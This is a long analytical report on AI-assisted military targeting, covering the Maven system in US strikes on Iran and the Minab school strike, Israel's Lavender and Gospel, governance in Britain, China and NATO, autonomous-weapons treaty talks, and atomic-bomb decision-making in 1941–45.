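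1. Data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications flows into a single map. Centcom's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Staff also load sites that analysts recorded years ago.
2. Computer-vision models find objects in the images and put a yellow box around each one. Analysts confirm or correct the labels.
3. Staff request a list by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and the software ranks the targets by strategic importance.
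4. For each target the software proposes a unit and a weapon, after comparing distance, fuel and time to strike. It also assesses the legal grounds for the strike, according to The Decoder, which relays The Guardian.
5. People review the target, a commander approves it and a crew launches the weapon.
6. The software takes in damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

Accounts differ on how much of this depended on Claude. Kane and Chaudhry, who rely on The Washington Post, write that Centcom used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. CSIS describes a narrower role, in which language models let analysts question the data in ordinary English and look for patterns in thousands of detections by other models. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports on a Pentagon affidavit in which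 officials said xAI's Grok helped to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The officials were trying to block a pollution lawsuit against xAI's data facilities, so they had a reason to make Grok sound indispensable, and the Pentagon was already in dispute with Claude's maker. The forces may well have used both models.

Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, according to RTÉ. By doctrine, those humans include intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and operational commanders. Centcom has not disclosed what rank approved a typical strike on Iran.

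### How much time the reviewers had

The United States hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its Iran operations, or one every 86 seconds on average, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If every target received 20 minutes of human review (an assumed figure), the work would take 333 person-hours, or 14 reviewers working for 24 hours without a break. If five specialists each spent 20 minutes on every target, it would take about 70 people working the same hours. A single commander approving every strike would have had an average of 86 seconds for each, even working all 24 hours.

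The pace then slowed. According to DefenseScoop, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave a total of "13,000 targets in 38 days", or about 342 a day. If each target took 20 minutes to review, five reviewers on duty at all times could cover that number.

The pace alone does not show that the review was careless, because these numbers are small for a large headquarters. Twenty people working 12-hour shifts for five days would have had 72 minutes of staff time for each of 1,000 targets. Staff had also picked many of the first day's targets before the war.

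Nobody has published how many people did the work. Tech Brew suggests that AI reduced the team to about 20 in Iran, but that figure seems to come from exercises in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS says that about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 people in those exercises. If 20 people handled the first day in Iran in 12-hour shifts, they had just over 14 minutes of staff time for all the work on each target.

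Before calling the review adequate, an outsider would need to know:

- How many people reviewed targets, what training they had and how many targets each of them handled in a shift.
- How review times varied. An average of 20 minutes could mean five minutes each for 900 targets and more than two and a half hours each for the other 100.
- Whether reviewers opened recent images and the original intelligence, or only Maven's summary.
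- How many targets they rejected. If they rejected none out of 1,000, either the list was perfect or the review was a formality.

Hegseth's cuts reduced Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). At 20 minutes per target and 12 hours a day, ten people could check 1,000 targets in about three days, while one person would need about four weeks.

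### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. In April, an Iranian prosecutor put the death toll at 156, down from the 168 that Iranian authorities first reported.

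The Pentagon does not appear to have released any findings on the Minab school strike by early December. Cooper ordered an investigation in March, so Centcom was at first investigating itself, and the Pentagon later moved the inquiry to a higher level. In July, Democratic senators demanded the results within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

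The fullest official findings therefore come from the United Nations. In September, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that American forces hit the school and that the attack was a war crime. The mission concluded that the United States knew there was a substantial risk of striking a civilian building and acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires, and the findings are not legally binding. The State Department said it gave them no credibility.

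The mission made a similar finding about a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd the same day, and said 22 civilians died in the strike. Centcom denies responsibility for it.

AI's part is known only from press reports. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, speaking anonymously, gave the Los Angeles Times the following account. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. By 2017 walls separated the two, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The old entry went into Maven, and the site became a recommended target for the first day of the war. Staff used Maven to do in several minutes much of the target-list work that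 had taken hours in past wars. Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the site.

Some Centcom staff also expected Maven to warn them about stale intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The company has since added a function that re-checks the intelligence behind each target.

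In March, officials had given The New York Times a different explanation, that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The two accounts are compatible, because the software seems to have processed a false record as its makers intended, while people trusted it to catch a mistake it had no function for detecting. This is an unusual form of automation bias, because the staff were relying on the machine to warn them of errors. If Maven also assessed the legality of the strike from the same record, its reasoning could have been sound and its conclusion still wrong, since a Revolutionary Guard base would have been a lawful target.

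The stale record looks like the main cause, and misplaced trust in Maven seems to have contributed. But the UN mission found that the United States had relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If that is right, somebody had a recent reason to look at the site, which makes the failure to notice a school harder to excuse.

Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that the law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. At Minab, the information reviewers checked probably mattered more than how long they spent checking it. A minute with a recent satellite image might have been enough to catch the error, which another twenty minutes with the database entry would not have revealed.

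Several human decisions made that minute less likely. The administration demanded an overwhelming first day, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Officials kept the few remaining civilian-harm staff out of the planning. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets* reports that Hegseth publicly promised "no stupid rules of engagement". A commander who hears that from a Secretary learns that his superiors will mind excessive force less than excessive caution.

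### Israel's systems in Gaza

The Israeli army has used at least two targeting systems in Gaza: the Gospel, which recommends buildings, and Lavender, which concerns people. According to Tech Brew, a former chief of staff of the army said that one of its AI systems could generate around 100 targets a day, whereas the army had previously generated about 50 a year. At that rate, the yearly total would be 730 times as high, and the army would need either far more reviewers or much shorter reviews.

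The main account of Lavender is an investigation that the journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 in the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. He interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The army disputed much of what they told him.

| Subject | Abraham's sources | The Israeli army |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to be militants; it marked as many as 37,000 | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack |
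| Errors | About 10 per cent, from a manual check of a sample | No published rate |
| Human review | Often about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Civilian deaths permitted | 15 or 20 for a junior militant, at times more than 100 for a senior commander | Officers weigh civilian harm against military advantage for each strike |

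Part of this dispute is over words, since a database that ranks people by suspicion could fit both descriptions. The army's approval logs could settle the factual dispute over review time, but the army has not published them. The officers had first-hand knowledge, though each saw only part of the war.

If the 10 per cent error rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender marked about 3,700 of them wrongly. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this figure is not a count of deaths. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review the whole list in 206 hours, or about 17 twelve-hour days. At 20 minutes per name, a staff of 20 working the same hours would need more than seven weeks. Abraham's sources said the army authorised wide use of the list after the sample check, which would mean that commanders knew the error rate and accepted it.

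### The limit on civilian deaths

Commanders, not Lavender or the Gospel, determined how many civilians an officer could kill to hit a target. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack on Israel, let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier conflicts in Gaza the limit had rarely reached ten. Commanders tightened some of the rules in November 2023. The Israeli army acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules of engagement had changed, but said its forces had consistently followed the law.

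An order changed the limit in a day, and no engineer had to change the software. Such an order can have a very large effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system proposes 100 targets. Officers expect no civilian deaths at 40 of them, three each at 30, twelve each at 20, and twenty each at the last ten.

| Limit per strike | Strikes permitted | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 |
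| 5 | 70 | 90 |
| 15 | 90 | 330 |
| 20 | 100 | 530 |

With the same list of targets, raising the limit from 5 to 20 permits 30 more strikes and 440 more deaths. The table counts every target as a militant. If ten of them are not, those ten are civilians whose deaths don't count towards the limit, and the people killed beside them die for no military gain.

Commanders set limits on expected civilian deaths long before they had AI. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. According to The New York Times that July, they proposed more than 50 such strikes and he approved them all. Such a limit determines who must approve a strike, which may or may not reduce the number of deaths.

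Centcom has not published a limit on expected civilian deaths for strikes in Iran. A strict limit might not have saved the school in Minab, because staff who believed a building belonged to the Revolutionary Guards would have expected few or no civilian deaths there.

### The case that AI makes strikes more precise

Supporters argue that these systems give people better information and more time to think about it. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it, according to CSIS. Stanley said that staff once moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and they could presumably copy a coordinate wrongly at each transfer. Commanders also need to know where civilians are, and Maven shows this on the same screen as the target. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed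 up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The Israeli army says that the Gospel improves its intelligence and helps it to strike precisely.

This is plausible, and Palantir's change after Minab is a good example of how it could work. Software that compares every entry in a target database with recent images would catch errors that staff don't have time to look for. A person familiar with the new function told the Los Angeles Times that it has already found some anomalies, though the newspaper does not report how many.

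The published evidence mostly concerns speed. The 18th Airborne Corps showed that a small team could match a large one in an exercise, where no civilians were at risk. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The press had already reported that figure in early 2024, and it probably understates the accuracy of today's models. It also has little bearing on the strike on the school in Minab, where the missiles seem to have been sent to coordinates from a database. On results in war, Klare reports that the White House claimed all of the more than 13,000 targets in Iran, presumably including the school, were legitimate.

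A more precise process can still make more mistakes if it strikes more targets. CSIS estimates that striking 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what was possible before Maven. If an older process got 5 per cent of 100 targets wrong, it produced five bad strikes. A newer one that gets 2 per cent of 1,000 targets wrong produces 20. Supporters can reply that the extra strikes destroy missiles before anyone launches them and may shorten the war. Those benefits belong in the calculation, but neither government has published an estimate of them.

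### No campaign without AI to compare

Armed forces also bombed the wrong buildings before they had AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the agency had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms office but got its location wrong, and that the databases it used did not show the embassy's current address. China did not accept that the bombing was an accident. If Tenet's account is right, the failure closely resembles the one at Minab.

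To show that AI made such errors more or less common, researchers would need to compare these strikes with similar ones that staff had prepared without it. The Iran campaign doesn't allow that comparison with earlier American campaigns, because the pace was higher, most of the civilian-harm staff had gone and the software was new, all at the same time. In Gaza, Israel loosened its limits on civilian deaths at about the time it began to use Lavender widely. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that civilian deaths soared while Israel was using AI to track targets, but they might have soared under the looser limits even without AI.

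Known cases are also a poor sample. The Minab strike became known worldwide because it killed more than 100 children in a school that had its own website. A strike that kills three men in a lorry after they are wrongly identified as a launcher crew may never be investigated. The two disputed strikes out of 13,000 are therefore a minimum count of errors and can't be used to estimate the error rate.

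The Pentagon could estimate the rate of wrong targets without publishing any of them. Independent investigators with security clearances could draw 300 strikes at random from the 13,000 and check each against recent images, witnesses and the approval log. If they found no wrong targets, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 per cent, which could still mean up to 130 strikes on wrong targets. If they also recorded the age of the intelligence and the length of the review, they could see whether errors were more common when reviews were rushed or intelligence was out of date.

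## How other states and alliances set the limits

Outside the United States, the same four questions apply to any government or alliance that adopts military AI: who approves a system, what tests it must pass, who can refuse it, and who outside the defence ministry can check. Britain has published detailed answers, NATO has published a few, and China almost none.

| Question | Britain | China | NATO |
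|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves? | Officials, at a level that rises with the risk, and occasionally ministers | Military bodies under the Communist Party's leadership; no public list of who approves what | The allies together for shared systems, each ally for its own forces |
| What must be tested? | Behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, and again after updates | No detailed public standard | Network security; a certification standard for AI has been in preparation |
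| Who can refuse? | Approving officials, and suppliers before they sign | Unclear below the top leadership | Any ally |
| Who outside can check? | Parliament, the press and an advisory panel | No independent body | Mainly national parliaments |

### Britain: approval depends on the risk

The main British rulebook is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It covers autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets or plans. A British version of Maven would therefore need approval as an AI system, whereas Directive 3000.09 seems not to cover such tools. JSP 936 exempts everyday products such as search engines, as well as office assistants used for low-risk work.

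Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, based on how bad and how likely the possible harm is. The Army, the Navy or another part of the ministry can approve minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee. Severe and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, an unelected senior civil servant who may approve them, or "by exception" to ministers.

The rating covers only the risk that remains when safeguards work as intended. Suppose a targeting tool gets 5 per cent of its targets wrong and the ministry expects reviewers to catch nine errors in ten (both figures are invented). The expected error rate after review is 0.5 per cent. If tired reviewers catch only half the errors, the rate is 2.5 per cent, five times what the approving official accepted. That official might also have been more junior, because the tool's rating was lowered on the assumption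 that reviewers would perform as expected.

The testing rules are stricter. Engineers must show how a system behaves across the full range of conditions it was designed for, at the edges of that range and beyond it. They must keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and after an update they must check old abilities as well as new ones. JSP 936 sets no general pass mark, but it suggests a project could argue that its software is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. This baseline is sensible only if the amount of work stays the same, because software that proposes more targets at the same error rate makes more errors.

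CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that a system can do well in tests and still fail six months into use, while JSP 936 requires only monitoring "at an appropriate rate". Teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the extra risk. The ministry calls JSP 936 an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools did not exist when it came out.

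British testers also depend on American companies. JSP 936 requires the ministry to have as much confidence in AI it buys as in AI it builds, but War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) explains that British testers get access to frontier models only through trust and goodwill. Some politicians also fear an American "kill switch" that could cut Britain off from a model in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon raised a similar fear about Anthropic, but it has far more bargaining power over American suppliers than Britain has.

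### Who can refuse in Britain

Britain's JSP 936 has no list of forbidden uses, because the Ministry of Defence thinks that acceptability depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. President Biden's 2024 framework, by contrast, prohibited some uses however well the software worked. JSP 936 does require staff to halt a system that is causing severe harm or is about to cause significant harm, and it forbids using AI when the ministry cannot get enough assurance about how the system will behave.

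Suppliers seem freer to refuse in Britain than in the United States. A member of parliament asked whether the law could force AI companies under contract to run fully autonomous lethal operations or mass surveillance. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, replied in April 2026 that the ministry "does not compel companies outside of contracts", according to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026). But the ministry could insist on a broad contract term, as the Pentagon did.

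Pollard also ruled out autonomous systems that operate without "context appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", this wording leaves officials to decide what is appropriate. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that by June 2026 British officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". JSP 936 is departmental policy, so the ministry could change it without a vote in Parliament.

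### Who checks the British ministry

Seventeen parts of British defence, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, have each named a senior officer for responsible AI. These officers oversee annual statements on whether their organisations follow the rules, but do not test or certify systems. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the first statements, called the ministry's work on responsible AI "formative". Every statement reported a shortage of qualified people, which is believable because it is awkward to admit and matches what GAO found at the Pentagon. The summary relies on self-reporting and gives no figures for systems, failures or refusals.

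An ethics panel of insiders and outsiders, including critics, had met ten times by October 2025. It reviews draft policies and some real cases, but it only advises.

A House of Lords committee concluded in December 2023 that the government's aspirations had "not lived up to reality", according to Wired-Gov's *Government warned to proceed with caution on AI in autonomous weapons*. Army Technology reported that the committee wanted human oversight at every stage and a ban on AI in nuclear command. The committee also wanted the Ministry of Defence to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The ministry was reluctant because a narrow definition "could become quickly outdated", a phrase a peer quoted in a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2024). That may be true, but without a definition legislators cannot tell which weapons a minister's promise covers.

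The House of Commons Defence Committee, by contrast, criticised the ministry in January 2025 for doing too little with AI. It recommended the technology industry's "fail fast" approach, according to the UK Defence Journal. One member told the Commons that the committee had left safety and law aside because the Lords had covered them (Parallel Parliament, *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence*, 2025). The Lords committee now has no inquiry under way.

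Meanwhile, in January 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence named 26 companies to develop software for Asgard, a programme meant to help the Army find and strike targets faster. Asgard is meant to help fulfil a government promise of "a tenfold increase in lethality" over ten years, as Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports. In June the head of the armed forces announced a task force to deliver AI rapidly. He told the same audience that he was "perhaps swayed by the AI doomsters" and secretly hoped that progress would slow, according to the ministry's *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026). Like the officers in the surveys, he wants the technology but does not fully trust it.

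### China: a Party army with few public records

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) serves the Communist Party first. Xi Jinping leads it as chairman of the Central Military Commission, and political officers share authority with commanders inside its units. The Party's hold on power depends on an army that follows its orders, which gives it an extra reason to be wary of weapons that act alone. But officers have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly if Xi wants them to.

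Chinese military writers have also published warnings that AI is hard to explain, that an enemy can deceive it with false data, and that commanders who rely on it may lose control of a battle. These articles show that the Party tolerates such doubts in print, but they are weaker evidence of what commanders do. Many of the writers work at academies and research institutes, where they may have no say over which systems the forces field. Some may describe technical problems because they hope to get money to solve them.

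Purchasing records give more direct evidence of practice. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* cites a Georgetown study of 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the PLA in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and defence institutes are central, but many newer suppliers also win work. The notices can show what the PLA buys and from whom, though presumably not its most secret purchases. They don't reveal what rank approves a strike or how many systems fail their tests.

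The institute says Xi's policy of "military-civil fusion" steers universities and companies towards military needs. A Chinese AI company would therefore probably find it much harder than Anthropic did to refuse the army, and it could not expect a court to protect it. The institute also notes that open sources show no single Chinese equivalent of Hegseth's pace-setting projects, though one may exist in secret.

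In a 2022 paper for talks in Geneva, China described the kind of autonomous weapon it considered unacceptable. One feature of this weapon was that nobody could stop it once it had started. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would restrict the PLA very little.

### NATO: shared software and national rules

NATO has 32 members, which supply nearly all its forces. In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for AI in defence: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles resemble the American and British ones and are just as general. According to the British rulebook, a NATO review board was developing a certification standard in November 2024 to make them more specific.

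NATO completed its purchase of a version of Palantir's Maven on 25 March 2025 (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). The allies agreed to buy it without competing bids, and the purchase took only six months, one of the fastest in NATO's history, according to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. NATO did not disclose the price. It had good reason to want a common system, because its members have struggled for decades with incompatible equipment, including radios that cannot communicate with each other and fuel nozzles that do not fit foreign tanks (Breaking Defense, 2025).

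After headquarters in Belgium and the Netherlands had installed the Maven Smart System, Vice Adm. Morley told the defence publisher Janes that NATO was only in the "foothills" of working out how to use it. He wanted AI to help with decisions under clear constraints. In 2026 NATO's security board cleared the system for exercises and real missions, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*. This clearance concerns the protection of secret data and does not establish how often the software mistakes civilian buildings, such as schools, for military ones.

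Each ally can forbid its own forces to take part in a strike. Britain also says it will apply its own legal and ethical rules to any AI it uses abroad. Officers from two countries could therefore see the same suggested target but have to meet different standards before acting on it. Outside oversight is also divided, because a national parliament can question its own ministers but no elected body has authority over NATO's headquarters.

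### What three unequal records can support

These records cannot show which government accepts the most risk. Britain publishes its ministry's weaknesses and China does not, so Britain will look worse on any count of known problems. Democracies also keep secrets. Israel's wartime limits on civilian deaths became public through anonymous officers and journalists.

Agreement between the Western cases is weaker evidence for their approach than it seems, because Britain, NATO and the United States took account of one another's principles when writing their own, and all three use or buy American software. They could all be making the same mistake, such as counting on human reviewers to catch errors.

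Comparing Britain and China is more useful for judging accountability than for judging how well each army tests its weapons. A British legislator can ask a minister whether staff followed a published testing rule, but an outsider does not know what China's rule is and so is less able to discover a failure. A secretive army could still test its weapons well.

NATO could run a much better comparison, because nine members were already using Maven when the alliance bought it. An auditor with the right clearances could give reviewers from each country the same set of targets, some of them wrong, and compare how many errors they caught. Since the reviewers would all be using the same software, differences in training and national rules would be easier to see.

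### Voluntary promises

Governments have also tried to agree on common limits. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. Those states promised legal reviews, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, testing throughout a system's life and a way to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration covers decision-support software as well as weapons. But it is not binding, no one checks compliance, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

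A series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain began in The Hague in 2023. China endorsed the closing statement there but not the longer one in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the states present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. Support seems to have fallen as the texts became more specific and rivalry grew.

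In November 2024, 162 states, including Britain, voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a UN General Assembly committee, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2024). In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument on such weapons. The votes show what most governments want, but they are not binding.

### The 2026 conference in Geneva

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one state can block the rest. The last type of weapon they banned was the blinding laser, in 1995.

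Before the review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on possible elements of new rules, without deciding whether the rules would be binding. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes the background. An earlier draft required "appropriate human judgement and control" but did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the campaign group Article 36. France, Germany and 40 other states thought the draft was ready for negotiation, but Britain did not join them.

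Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian. The United States proposed spending five years drafting non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Russia and Israel also opposed binding rules.

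The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons over two years. Experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Britain, which had considered existing law sufficient, joined the consensus (UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*).

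Bot Mutiny's headline calls the outcome a collapse, while the UN's disarmament chief called it a "significant achievement". The states that wanted a treaty lost their main demand but kept a binding protocol on the agenda. They will face the same obstacle in 2028, because any party will still be able to veto the result.

### The case for a treaty and the case against

The Red Cross argues that autonomous weapons cannot reliably follow the laws of war. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and Georgia Haines, one of its legal advisers, told WGCU that machines may miss signals a human would understand. Supporters of this view also worry about who will get the weapons, since someone could program a cheap swarm to kill everyone carrying a protest poster. The danger may already be real. War on the Rocks describes a Russian drone that reportedly killed three Ukrainian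 civilians in July 2026 with no human involvement.

A treaty would also be harder to undo than national policy. NSPM-11 cancelled the American list of prohibited uses with one signature, whereas a state has to leave a treaty openly and usually after giving notice.

Opponents reply that the laws of war already cover every weapon. Pollard, quoted by UA.News, adds that autonomous systems can reduce the risk to troops and work where an enemy blocks access. Verification is an even harder problem, because a drone that needs a human's approval can look identical to one that does not, and an engineer can remove the need for approval with a software update. States that obey the rules might then face an enemy that only pretends to obey them.

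This objection is strong against any treaty that depends on inspecting drones. It is weaker against rules on how armed forces use them, such as a ban on attacking people without human approval, because investigators can sometimes establish afterwards what happened. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspection system either.

Frustrated by the consensus rule, a group of states negotiated a ban on landmines outside the UN process in 1997. The United States never joined, but over time it stopped deploying mines and cut its stockpile, WGCU reports. A treaty can therefore influence a country that rejects it. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the ban because they fear Russia, which suggests that such limits weaken when a state feels threatened.

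SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, thinks states partly agree on more detailed positions, and that the argument over whether to have a treaty hides this. It also warns that governments may be missing a chance to connect the talks on weapons with the broader talks on military AI. In Gaza and in the strike on the Minab school, software recommended or helped process targets, but people approved the attacks. A treaty limited to weapons that choose their own targets would not have covered either case.

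## Decisions about the atomic bomb up to August 1945

Most records of how armed forces use AI are still secret, but historians have had decades to study the files on the first atomic bombs. Very few people took part in the main decisions, which historians can follow from late 1941, when President Franklin Roosevelt committed the United States to serious work on a bomb, to August 1945, when two bombs killed more than 100,000 people in Japan.

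### The small group in charge

From late 1941, five men known as the Top Policy Group were responsible for broad policy on the bomb. According to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, they were Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army's chief of staff, Gen. George Marshall, and two scientists who ran wartime research, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Wallace was the only elected official among them. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's 1945 history, lists only Wallace, Stimson and Bush of the five as present when the group met on 16 December 1941. It also says that officials often left the bomb out of their written records for security, so the records now open to the public have gaps.

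In September 1942 Stimson and Bush set up a Military Policy Committee to supervise the work. Its members were Bush, who chaired it, Rear Adm. William Purnell, Maj. Gen. Wilhelm Styer and Brig. Gen. Leslie Groves. Groves, an Army engineer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, ran the project from day to day. In *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, Bush (1942) described the committee as in charge of developing the bombs and of "the plans for their use as a weapon". Military officers therefore held three of the four seats on the committee formally responsible for those plans nearly three years before a bomb existed, although the Top Policy Group kept its authority over broad policy.

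In his report, Bush asked for $315 million on top of the $85 million already available. He wanted to move quickly mainly because he thought Germany might be six months or a year ahead, but he admitted that comparisons with enemy programmes were "nearly pure speculation". In terms of the earlier model of delay and failure, the estimated harm from delay depended almost entirely on a guess about Germany's progress. Roosevelt approved the programme on 28 December. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, "no single decision" created the project, because a series of smaller commitments had already made his approval inevitable. Before Germany surrendered in May 1945, Groves had told the new president, Harry Truman, that the target had always been Japan.

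### How secrecy limited objections

Groves's security rule, called compartmentalisation, was that people should know only what their own job required. A technician in Tennessee who watched dials on a uranium separator usually didn't know she was helping to make a bomb, so she could not object to it. Scientists who did know had to send their objections through Groves's chain of command. They also had no access to the secret intelligence on Japan, which made it hard for them to argue that the war could end without the bomb.

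In *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of declassified documents, Burr (2005) reports that Groves kept the physicist Leo Szilard, the most outspoken of these scientists, under surveillance. Burr also notes that Soviet spies in the United States and Britain had told Moscow about the project. Secrecy therefore worked better against most of Congress and the project's own staff than against the Soviet Union, the rival that worried American officials most by 1945.

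When Truman became president in April 1945, after almost three months as vice president, he knew very little about the bomb. Stimson and Groves gave him his first full briefing on 25 April. They brought a three-page memo on the dangers of the bomb and a 23-page one on the project, and the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes. Groves recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much new material in that time. Truman was now the only person who could overrule everyone else in the project, but he depended on its leaders for nearly everything he knew about it.

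### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, later scientific head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) names eight of them, including Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. Teller suggested that a bomb might get so hot that nitrogen nuclei in the air would fuse and heat the air around them until the whole atmosphere burned. Oppenheimer was worried enough to travel to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Bethe said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and would not have made the trip, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

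Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on the question in 1943, but it does not seem to be public. The version that historians use is report LA-602, which they wrote with Cloyd Marvin and dated August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. Their argument compares two rates. Very hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse. It loses energy when its electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. The safety factor is

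S = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

and the burning can spread only if S is below 1.

The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. For their worst case, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted every time they touched and that all the energy stayed in the heated air. Even then, S remained above 1, although it fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees.

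The practical margin was much wider, because no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's estimate that the bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. The Nagasaki bomb would have fit in a cylinder of about six cubic metres. Even with a bomb of the required size, the electrons would lose further energy to the light passing through the hot air, which would stop the reaction.

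Konopinski, Marvin and Teller are less confident in the report's last lines, where they mention a remote chance that the air might burn in some less simple way. They call for more work because the argument is complex and lacks good experimental foundations. In October 1945 Teller wrote that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the physicists had to extrapolate further from what they knew. A much more thorough calculation in 1979 found that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way.

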